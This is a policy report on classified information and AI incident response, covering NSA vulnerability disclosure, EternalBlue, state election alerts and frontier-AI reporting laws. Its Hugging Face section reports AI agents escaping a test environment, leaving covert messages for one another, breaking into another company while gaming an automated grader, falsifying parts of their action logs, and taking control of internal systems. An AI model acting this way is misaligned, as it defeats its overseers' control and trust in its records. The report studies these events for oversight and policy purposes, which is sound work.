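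Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI has since proposed for such flaws. First, the software's maintainers and their technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. Organizations that need time to prepare then get a head start, followed by government, a wider group of companies, and finally the public. The responders would revisit the timetable if attackers exploited the flaw, if details leaked, or if a stalled repair increased the risk to users.

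### Defending systems and breaking into them

The NSA protects government systems and breaks into foreign ones, and the same software flaws often affect both. During the PHP emergency, it advised companies to take systems offline if they couldn't install the patch immediately. If it had discovered the flaws first, it would have had obvious reasons both to tell PHP's developers and to keep the flaws secret so it could use them.

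A company that hears "we can't tell you yet" cannot know which reason applies. If the NSA is waiting for a patch, the silence will end when the patch is ready. But if it is keeping a flaw for spying and hasn't told the software's maker, nobody is writing a patch, and the silence could continue until a criminal or foreign government finds the flaw too.

The government has a serious argument for keeping some flaws secret. Rob Joyce, an NSA veteran who was then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that it may need them against capable adversaries who might otherwise go undetected (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, told the Post that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". If the NSA gave up its access to a foreign hacking group, it might lose warning of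 the next attack on an American company.

NSA directors have answered critics by saying that the agency discloses most of the software flaws it finds. Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* reports that Admiral Michael Rogers put the share at 91%. That figure doesn't account for how dangerous each flaw is. An agency could disclose 91 minor flaws, keep secret nine that gave access to most of the world's computers, and report the same percentage.

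### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides whether to reveal or keep a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) is its public charter. The charter favors disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. It sets out these steps:

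1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs. The agency describes the flaw, names the affected products, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest in the flaw then has five business days to agree or object.
3. If there is an objection, the agencies' experts try to settle it. If they can't, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it can't reach consensus. An agency that disagrees can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
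4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

The board has members from the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, as well as the CIA, the White House budget office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department's delegation and the FBI to the Justice Department's. No software company or outside expert has a seat.

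The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, whether agencies have another way to get the same access, and whether disclosure would expose their methods. It also considers relations with industry and foreign partners. The board can choose a course between full disclosure and silence, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or informing the maker indirectly.

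The charter exempts some flaws that the government learned about under agreements with partners or uses in sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. The other board members receive only counts of these flaws, so even officials with clearances can't fully check what their colleagues are keeping.

Critics have also complained that the NSA keeps too many flaws secret while running the secretariat (TechTarget, 2020). The secretariat doesn't decide the outcome alone, but it handles every submission. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to the process. Public disclosures alone reached 10,740 in August 2026, about twice January's figure. If AI increases the government's own discoveries at a similar rate, a board that normally meets once a month will struggle to consider each one carefully.

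### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. Much of what is publicly known about its use comes from former employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, and the NSA didn't respond to the paper's questions. The former employees said that the agency used the tool for more than five years and that the intelligence it produced was "unreal". Officials discussed whether the flaw it exploited was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept using the tool.

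It is still unclear how the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. Their first release, in August 2016, led the Obama administration to decide that the NSA should warn the affected companies. According to the Post, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, though Microsoft would neither confirm nor deny that the agency was its source (Packet Storm, *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*). Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue itself (International Business Times, *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*).

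On May 12 criminals used a modified version to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom to unlock them. It reached computers in over 150 countries, and hospitals in Britain were among the victims. SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* puts the number of computers at more than 300,000.

The NSA's defenders can point out that a patch had been available for about two months. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA had identified the risk and Microsoft had fixed it, but no senior official had told the world how serious it was. Secrecy probably contributed to that failure, because explaining why this patch mattered more than others would have come close to admitting that the NSA had lost a hacking tool.

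An earlier warning would have given users years instead of weeks to update, and might have left the thieves with a tool that worked only on unpatched computers. Critics quoted in the Post asked what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had struck in 2014, before the US military had updated some of its most vulnerable software, or if Microsoft had had no patch ready. The intelligence from EternalBlue may have prevented serious harm over those five years, but nobody outside the government can weigh its benefits against the publicly known damage, because the benefits are still secret.

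It's also uncertain whether anyone formally reviewed the decision to keep the flaw. A version of the equities process had existed since 2010, but security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* (Schneier on Security) that the public didn't know whether every flaw went through it or whether officials revisited old decisions. The charter published six months after WannaCry requires a yearly review, which addresses part of his complaint.

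### The Windows flaw of January 2020

Less than three years later, the NSA handled another Windows flaw very differently, by reporting it to Microsoft. The flaw, CVE-2020-0601, was in how Windows checked the digital certificates used to authenticate software and websites. An attacker could exploit it to make a malicious program look as if it came from a trusted company. Microsoft released a patch on January 14, 2020 and publicly credited the NSA. A senior NSA official urged "everyone to take action", and CISA gave government agencies 10 days to install the patch, according to ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020).

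Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA* (2020) reported that neither Microsoft nor the NSA had seen anyone use the flaw. The NSA could therefore issue a prominent public warning without revealing that it was watching an attacker. Its name on the warning also gave users a reason to install the patch quickly, which they hadn't had in March 2017.

The case shows that the NSA can reveal a serious flaw under its own name before an attack, but not that it would give up another EternalBlue. The public doesn't know when the NSA found the 2020 flaw, so the agency could have used it for a while before reporting it, although Duo's *Microsoft Patches Flaw in Windows Cryptography Component* cites reporting that the NSA told Microsoft fairly promptly. Outsiders also don't know how useful the flaw would have been for spying. The NSA may have found it easy to give up because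 it undermined trust in the government's own Windows computers.

### AI incidents with no adversary

A control incident may involve no adversary to keep information from. If an agent leaves its test environment through a fault in the company's own software, there is no intruder to watch and no foreign group that would change its messages once the company explained what happened.

The government could still have a source to protect if it learned of the incident by spying. Suppose the NSA intercepted messages in which engineers at a foreign company discussed how their AI agent had escaped. No adversary caused the escape, but a warning to American developers could reveal that the NSA reads the engineers' messages.

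Operational security may also matter for a few hours if the agent is still running. An agent that can read the company's internal chat might find the plan to shut it down. The engineers would need to talk somewhere the agent can't reach, but they wouldn't need to classify anything.

An unrepaired weakness is a better reason for secrecy. If the agent escaped through a fault in software that many developers use, publishing the details at once could help an attacker or another agent do the same. An embargo like the one for PHP would make sense while the software's maker prepared a patch. But AI developers can't always patch a model. They may need to retrain one that keeps looking for ways around its limits, with no guarantee of success, and they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If secrecy lasts until the repair is complete, it could last indefinitely, so it needs a deadline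 or some other condition that ends it.

A dangerous capability can justify a delay even when there is no specific flaw to fix. An article in Lawfare argues that restricting access to a powerful model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. That time comes mostly from control over the model, not from silence about what it can do. After the PHP patch came out, OpenAI publicly described what researchers had done with its models while the one Calif used to develop the exploits was still unreleased. The delay is useful only until other developers catch up. Biology is harder because human bodies can't be patched like software, so instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. Even then, officials could disclose that a model had produced such instructions without publishing them.

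Gaps in monitoring also remain sensitive. A detailed public list of actions that a company's monitors miss could help a future attacker. The list could also end up in later models' training data, though it is uncertain how much that would help a misbehaving agent.

The NSA still has a conflict of interest when an incident begins by accident. If a developer told the agency's Super Intelligence Security Center about a fault that also existed in a foreign company's agents, the NSA might want to use the fault to spy on that company's customers. The equities process covers flaws in "information systems and technologies", which could include AI agents, but its 2017 charter doesn't specifically address them. The developer could still warn others itself, because its own records would normally remain unclassified.

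## Can AI developers find the fault without the government's evidence?

Developers can usually find the fault without the government's evidence, because most of the evidence about why an AI agent misbehaved is in their own records, which normally stay unclassified. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the two companies traced the attack to OpenAI by comparing their own records. The government's evidence is more useful when engineers need to know who attacked the agent, or what happened on computers that neither the developer nor the victim can examine.

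### What engineers need to know

To diagnose a fault, engineers need to know which version of the model was running and what instructions it had. They need a record of the agent's tool calls (its requests to other programs, such as a web browser or a payment system) and logs of what those programs did in response. They also need a list of the accounts, files and networks the agent had permission to use. With all of this, they can try to reproduce the failure, changing one thing at a time until it stops.

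*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task and the agent's surroundings, such as a web page containing malicious text. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. One incident can involve all three. If a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads is a system factor. The developer can improve the filtering without learning who wrote the page.

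Agents are harder to diagnose than chatbots because they do more between the instruction and the harm. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. An agent chooses tools and data as it works, so the combination that caused an incident may never have existed during testing. The researchers therefore want developers to record what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which versions of its tools it used, what it told other agents, and which tasks it handed to them. Even good records can be hard to put in order, because the clocks on different machines may be out of sync.

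Which records to keep also depends on their purpose. An engineer wants to reproduce the failure, while a prosecutor needs evidence that will stand up in court. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which purpose incident reports should serve. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. Six months may be too short if an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory a little at a time.

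### Who has which evidence

The table shows who would usually hold each kind of evidence when a developer runs its own agent. The last column is an inference from the work intelligence agencies do, not a record of what they have supplied in AI incidents.

| Evidence | Developer | Affected organization | What an agency might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model, earlier saved copies and training records | Usually nothing | Signs that somebody stole the model or tampered with it |
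| Instructions | The agent's instructions, its written reasoning and the pages it read | Any messages the agent sent | Who planted hidden instructions, and why |
| Tool calls and action logs | The agent's requests and the replies it received | The effects on its own systems | Activity on foreign servers that neither company can examine |
| Permissions | The access the developer gave the agent | Which of its accounts the agent used | Who else has the same stolen passwords |
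| Ability to rerun the failure | The model and the software around it | A copy of the damaged system | The attacker's own tools |

A customer who runs the agent may have most of the logs. If someone downloads a model and runs it at home, the developer may have no record of what it did.

Agencies also need information from companies. In the example of the misbehaving agent, the intelligence agency knows about the web page but not which companies' agents have opened it. Asking a developer whether any of its agents visited that address would reveal the secret. The agency could instead ask for a month of browsing logs and search them privately. That would protect the source, but the company would have to hand over far more data, including some about customers, and its engineers would learn nothing from the request. If the agency found a match, it would still have to decide whether to tell the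 engineers.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment, left messages for one another in places not meant for messages, and broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this would probably count as a control incident under the guidance published in October. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had described federal recommendations for responding to AI malfunctions as work the government still planned to do.

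The sequence below comes mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

- **July 11–13:** The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Responders saw no connection to Hugging Face.
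- **July 20:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- **August 26:** OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published separate reports.

By July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws that let them in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had also hired outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from, and could see that an AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it. As SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*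 points out, OpenAI supplied the part of the account that Hugging Face couldn't.

OpenAI, by contrast, had the agents' records but didn't know that they belonged to the Hugging Face case. Three details connected the two investigations on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account that OpenAI was examining. The companies could compare these details the same day because nobody had to approve the exchange on national security grounds.

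OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on July 17, but OpenAI was asking about its own data, not its agents. If Hugging Face already had the server address and had mentioned it then, OpenAI might have found the cause three days earlier. The published accounts don't establish when Hugging Face found the address.

Other companies also had pieces of the evidence. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on an outside computing service and matched them with its own records, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). JFrog, whose software the agents used to get out, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings.

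No step in the published accounts required a security clearance, though some of the people involved may hold one. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that classification delayed the response. If an agency had held the server address in a Secret report, however, Hugging Face would have needed permission before comparing findings with OpenAI.

The clearest delays happened inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In May, one team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. After another alert on June 27, responders traced the activity to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now estimates that its newer monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning,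 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### What outside investigators could learn

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the reasoning that the agents had written down. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

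The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as trying to steal the answers to their test. The outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. Someone who believed the earlier explanation might concentrate on hiding the answers, which wouldn't fix the impossible tasks. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did to its systems, but OpenAI had the best evidence of why they did it.

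The investigators' findings also depended on who chose the records. For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the investigators already had. They revised their report substantially as a result. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on the third visit that it was what one agent called itself. An intelligence official choosing a few lines for an engineer could easily leave out something important too, because the official may not know which details the engineer needs.

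The investigators couldn't rerun the failure with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. This made another escape less likely but made a full diagnosis harder. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The team at OpenAI had agreed to a narrower set of questions, which excluded how the behavior arose in training.

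In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions, though the examples the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. Other transcripts had pieces missing. The investigators saw no sign that agents had successfully deleted messages from their main message board, but they couldn't rule it out, because agents later gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems. Records held elsewhere are especially valuable in that situation, whether they come from the victim or another company, as they did here, or from an intelligence agency that happened to be collecting the same network traffic.

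OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the investigators' report before publication, and it cut some details about its models to protect its intellectual property. The investigators wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI hadn't cut anything important to their conclusions. A security clearance wouldn't have changed this, because the secrecy was commercial.

### Why classified evidence is hard to use in a lab

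Even if an agency has a fact the engineers need and is willing to show it to someone with a clearance, many of the engineers will be unable to get one. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), notes that responding to a crisis will often require clearances that only US citizens can obtain, which shuts out many of the AI experts working in the United States. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, lets an agency give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access for a specific project, but only for compelling reasons.

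Citizens typically wait several months for a Secret clearance, by LawAI's estimate, and may wait from six months to more than a year for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Past drug use may disqualify some people or discourage them from applying, and LawAI expects this to matter particularly in Silicon Valley. In the Hugging Face case, 44 days passed between the end of the attack and the final reports. An engineer who applied for a clearance the day OpenAI found the cause would probably still have been waiting when the company published its report.

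Even an engineer with a clearance can't take a Secret report back to her desk. She has to read it somewhere approved for classified material, which for compartmented intelligence means a specially accredited room. The model, its code and its logs are on the company's ordinary network. If the report contains the address of the malicious web page, she can't search the logs for it on that network, because typing the address would put classified information on an unapproved computer. The agency must first either release the address for use on the company's network or move a copy of the logs to a classified one.

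Moving the logs creates another difficulty because there are so many of them. Most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face case were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to read them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They judged that without AI the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available. An agency that wanted to compare a similar collection with a classified intercept would need a capable model on a classified network. ISOO's March notice allows for this on approved systems. It advises agencies to consult their technology, security and classification staff before allowing classified information on any AI system, and that consultation would be easier before an incident than during one.

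Investigators also need a model whose safeguards don't block the work. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI services, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours when it would normally have taken days, and no stolen credentials left the company's network. Investigators at OpenAI ran into similar filters, which OpenAI switched off for them. An intelligence agency could do as Hugging Face did and run a downloadable model on the machines that hold the secret data.

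Somebody still has to check the results. The AI analysts at OpenAI made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and they tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. On a classified network, fewer people would be available to notice such mistakes.

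### Bringing experts into government

LawAI looked at how quickly the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. Most of the relevant expertise is in companies, universities and nonprofits, because the government's teams are small and overstretched. Agencies would need people within days or weeks, but even the faster ways of hiring routinely take three to six months, not counting any time needed for a security clearance.

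LawAI examined three of these routes in detail, and each has a limitation. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the government share the cost of borrowing an expert, but not from a for-profit company, which rules out the leading AI developers. Agencies can appoint people from industry as temporary experts or consultants, but these appointees can't do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to the normal hiring process, allows a wider range of work but has no way to split the cost, so a highly paid engineer might have to take a large pay cut.

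An engineer at an AI developer may also own company stock that creates a conflict of interest with government work, and few people would sell their stock for a job lasting a few weeks. Her employer may refuse to lend her, because the crisis is also when it needs her most.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps of experts who already have clearances and train together before a crisis. It also recommends that agencies list the AI specialists they already employ, write crisis-response clauses into future contracts, and get better at recruiting technical staff. For new applicants, it suggests granting clearances faster, partly by using more interim ones, and treating past drug use more consistently. It also recommends a new hiring route for people from private companies.

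These findings come from interviews and an analysis of hiring rules. The crises in LawAI's report are hypothetical, so it doesn't show that slow clearances have made a real AI incident worse. The report is also mainly about getting experts into government service. OpenAI's engineers didn't need government jobs to investigate OpenAI's agents, and the same would be true at any developer that already had the evidence it needed. A reserve corps would help more when an agency had to understand a foreign model, or when the developer itself was under suspicion.

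### An invented example with hospitals

Suppose a company's AI agent starts reusing stolen credentials and gets into four more hospitals every day. The engineers could stop it if they knew which credentials to block. An intelligence agency knows, because it is watching the criminals who stole them, but its report is classified Secret. The agency takes two days to decide that a cleared engineer may read the report and act on it. The company then takes three days to find an engineer with clearance. In those five days, the agent gets into 20 more hospitals.

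All the numbers are made up, but we can use them to compare different delays. The table shows how many hospitals the agent reaches before the engineers can act, assuming they can block the credentials as soon as they know them.

| Situation | Delay | Additional hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The company looks for an engineer after the agency's review | 5 days | 20 |
| The company looks for an engineer during the review | 3 days | 12 |
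| A cleared engineer is already available | 2 days | 8 |
| The developer finds the credentials in its own logs after a day | 1 day | 4 |
| The developer's logs identify the credentials immediately | None | 0 |

In the last row, the agency could take five days or five months without affecting any hospital, because the engineers already have what they need. Secrecy also causes no loss if the company can shut the agent down at once. The company can do that without understanding the fault, but it should understand the fault before turning the agent back on.

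A real incident wouldn't spread at a steady rate. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one machine to broad control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. At that speed, most of the damage could happen before a two-day review was finished, even if an engineer with a security clearance were immediately available.

The developer's logs don't help if criminals are running a copy of the agent on their own computers. The company may have no record of what the copy is doing and no way to turn it off. The hospitals could still protect themselves by changing the stolen passwords, but someone would have to tell them which ones to change.

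## What can states and civilian regulators do without clearances?

State officials and civilian regulators can do a lot without clearances, because they can act on a company's own report or an unclassified warning. But they often can't get an explanation of why a warning matters. The best-documented example is Russia's targeting of state election systems in 2016. Federal agencies gave the states usable technical alerts within weeks, but many election officials didn't learn for about a year that their states had been targets. Because that was a cyber case with a foreign adversary, it is a better guide to attacks on AI agents than to agents that go wrong on their own.

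### The election alerts of 2016

Most of what is known comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), which replaces most states' names with numbers and still has passages blacked out. In June 2016 an intruder got into Illinois's voter registration database through its website. State staff noticed a surge in traffic on July 12 and took the site offline the next day. The FBI contacted them later that month.

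On August 18 the FBI sent technical staff in the states an unclassified alert, known as a FLASH, that listed internet addresses from the Illinois attack. It didn't attribute the attack to Russia or anyone else. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and a federally supported center through which states share cyber warnings then asked the states to search their logs for those addresses. The replies, together with data from the center's own sensors, showed that 20 states besides Illinois had connected to at least one address on the list, for a total of 21.

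The federal government found most of the targets by asking people without clearances to check an unclassified list. DHS depended almost entirely on the states to report what they found.

Federal officials knew more than they put in the alerts. By late August Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had personally concluded that the Russians had tried to get into systems in all 50 states. By late September DHS had determined that Russian government hackers had potentially targeted 21 states. A second round of alerts in October listed more addresses, many unrelated to Russia, because DHS preferred to warn too much rather than too little. The intelligence agencies first attributed the activity against state election systems to Russia in a December 29 report, seven weeks after the election.

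Even without that attribution, some states used the alerts well. Officials in two states blocked addresses that had scanned their systems. The FLASH took six days to reach the state the committee calls State 2, through an association of state officials, and State 2 forwarded it to its counties two days later. One recipient found a listed address in its records, investigated, and called the FBI about a suspected intrusion.

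Elsewhere the alerts had little effect. To technical staff, they were a few more suspicious addresses among the thousands that constantly probed their systems. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that very few state technology directors told their election officials about the alerts. In State 17, technical staff received a warning and didn't share it with anyone else in the state government.

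### Why the states waited until September 2017

At a Senate hearing on June 21, 2017, a DHS official testified that the owners of the targeted systems in all 21 states, meaning the people who ran the networks, had been told. Many election officials learned from that hearing or from the press that Russia had targeted 21 states. Nobody had contacted their offices, so many assumed their states weren't among them, and some said so in press releases. DHS didn't hold a call with all 50 states until September. It then phoned the affected states one by one over the next several days.

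Classification explains only part of this. The table separates the causes, and its last column is a judgment from the committee's evidence.

| What went wrong | Likely cause | Would a clearance have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Election officials didn't know that their states were targets | DHS told network staff, who rarely passed the news on | No, a phone call would have been enough |
| Technical staff treated the alerts as routine | The alerts didn't explain who was behind the activity or why it mattered | Probably, if the missing context was classified |
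| In August 2016 the homeland security secretary told states that he knew of no specific threat to the election system | He didn't think he had heard about the Illinois breach, then more than seven weeks old | No |
| Officials hesitated to speak publicly | They feared making voters distrust the election | No |

The committee found that the alerts "did not provide enough information or go to the right people". It doesn't say how much of the missing information was classified, and outsiders can't measure that because passages are blacked out. Some of the missing information didn't exist yet. A partly censored footnote mentions NSA information that the government didn't have until April 2017.

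For State 2, there was a longer delay inside the federal government. On October 4, 2016, a county administrator called the FBI about a possible intrusion, and the FBI sent out the technical details ten days later. In December 2017, the state's top election officials told the committee that nobody had ever attacked their systems. The FBI's Secret memo formally advising DHS of the investigation is dated May 29, 2018. The unclassified part of the report doesn't explain the delay, which could have come from the secrecy of the investigation, classification, or neglect.

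The same mistakes could easily happen with AI. If CISA sent every state the address of the malicious web page in the running example, a network administrator could block it in minutes. But the official who runs the unemployment office, and has just bought an AI agent to read claimants' documents, might never hear about it. She would need to know that the page attacks agents in particular, and an unclassified notice could include that without revealing that anyone had intercepted a message.

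### Clearances, briefings and better phone lists

DHS set out to clear up to three election officials in each state, and by August 2018 it had cleared 92. Some officials instead got a one-day read-in, which let them hear a single Secret briefing. By late 2017 every state's election officials had received one or the other. In February 2018 DHS, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence briefed state and local election officials at the Secret level. The head of the state election directors' association called the briefing "incredibly valuable" but said it hadn't answered all their questions.

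The committee supported the clearances but warned against expecting much from them. At the Secret level, officials would see little more than limited context for the agencies' conclusions. The committee also noted that states might learn to take DHS warnings more seriously than other warnings, which requires no clearance.

Some of the most useful changes were unclassified. DHS made a contact list that included both technical staff and election officials, offered remote scans of state systems, and supported a new center for sharing election security information. But in January 2018 one state expected to wait four to six months for DHS to inspect its systems in person. The federal government has also ended its funding for the election center and then for the wider state center in 2025.

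### What a governor may see

*Executive Order 13549* (2010) set up the program for sharing classified information with state, local and tribal governments and with private companies. DHS manages the program. A federal agency has to sponsor each person's clearance, normally no higher than Secret, and a state office can hold Secret documents only if a federal agency has inspected and accredited the office.

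A governor who signs a nondisclosure agreement may receive classified information without the usual background investigation, unless the official granting access finds disqualifying conduct. The rule permits access but gives the governor no right to any particular report, and the governor can't extend the access to anyone else. If the FBI told a governor in a Secret briefing that criminals were using an AI agent to get into the state's hospitals, the governor couldn't repeat it to an uncleared health commissioner. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* called such access "a mixed blessing" for this reason, and suggested that some people might prefer to do without it.

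The private-sector part of the program covers people critically involved in protecting infrastructure, including owners, operators and selected experts. A power company clearly qualifies, but an AI developer might need DHS to decide that it does.

These are the terms of the order as President Obama issued it. DHS was still granting security clearances to state officials in 2018, but it is unconfirmed whether every provision remains unchanged in December 2026. A state should check before basing an emergency plan on the order.

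### What companies must report

State laws give regulators a source of information that doesn't depend on the intelligence agencies. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models ("frontier models") to report "critical safety incidents". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act, SB 315, closely follows the definitions in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring.

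| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours after the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | January 2027 |
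| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Usually 15 days, less for deaths or disrupted infrastructure | December 2027 at the earliest |

The state deadlines are shorter when an incident threatens people's lives. California's is 24 hours for an imminent public threat, according to Brookings. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois also sets a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must tell whichever authority has jurisdiction.

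A California incident report can be short. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it must include the nature of the incident, when it occurred, and whether it was associated with a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois must set up a way for anyone to report incidents, so a hospital technician who sees an AI agent misbehaving could report it directly to the state.

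These laws are weak because they cover few incidents. California's definition includes theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. An agent that copies a company's files to an unfamiliar server, as in the running example, probably doesn't qualify, so the state might never hear of it even if nothing about it were classified.

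### Reporting an event the government has secrets about

A company could usually still meet these duties while a federal agency held classified findings about the same incident, by reporting what its own records showed and leaving out what the agency had told it. In the running example, it could describe the copied files and the unknown server without mentioning the foreign group.

A harder case arises when only classified information makes an event reportable. Suppose a developer's logs show that somebody copied a model's weights. A cleared employee then learns in a briefing classified Secret that the thieves used the model in an attack that injured people. The injuries make the theft a critical safety incident, but she can't tell the colleagues who file the company's reports about them.

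It is unsettled whether the 72-hour clock in Illinois has started. The employee knows enough to support a reasonable belief, and a court might attribute her knowledge to the company, but it might not if the law forbids her to share it. The company could avoid the problem by reporting every theft of weights it finds in its own logs, whether or not it knows that anyone was hurt.

Other points are also open:

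- **State disclosure laws.** Executive Order 13549 keeps information that an agency shares under the program in federal control and exempts it from state disclosure laws. The order relies on a statute that covers state and local governments, so it's less clear how far the exemption protects a company. Other federal secrecy rules would probably protect the classified briefing anyway, but they wouldn't excuse the company from reporting its own logs.
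- **Requests to wait.** An agency might ask a company not to report while it watches an intruder. An informal request probably doesn't suspend a state deadline. California lets developers leave national security details out of the safety documents they publish, but that provision doesn't cover incident reports.
- **European regulators.** A US company can't give the EU's AI Office classified US information without permission. The AI Act requires "relevant information" about a serious incident and doesn't explain what to do when another government has made some of it secret.

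California can also share a report with the federal government. The Legislature told state officials to "strongly consider" the risks to national security and trade secrets before sending one. It also exempted the reports from the state's public records law. If a federal agency classified its copy, California should still be able to use its own, since neither the state nor the company made the report for the federal government. No court appears to have tested this in a case about an AI incident.

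### Two delays without a known role for classification

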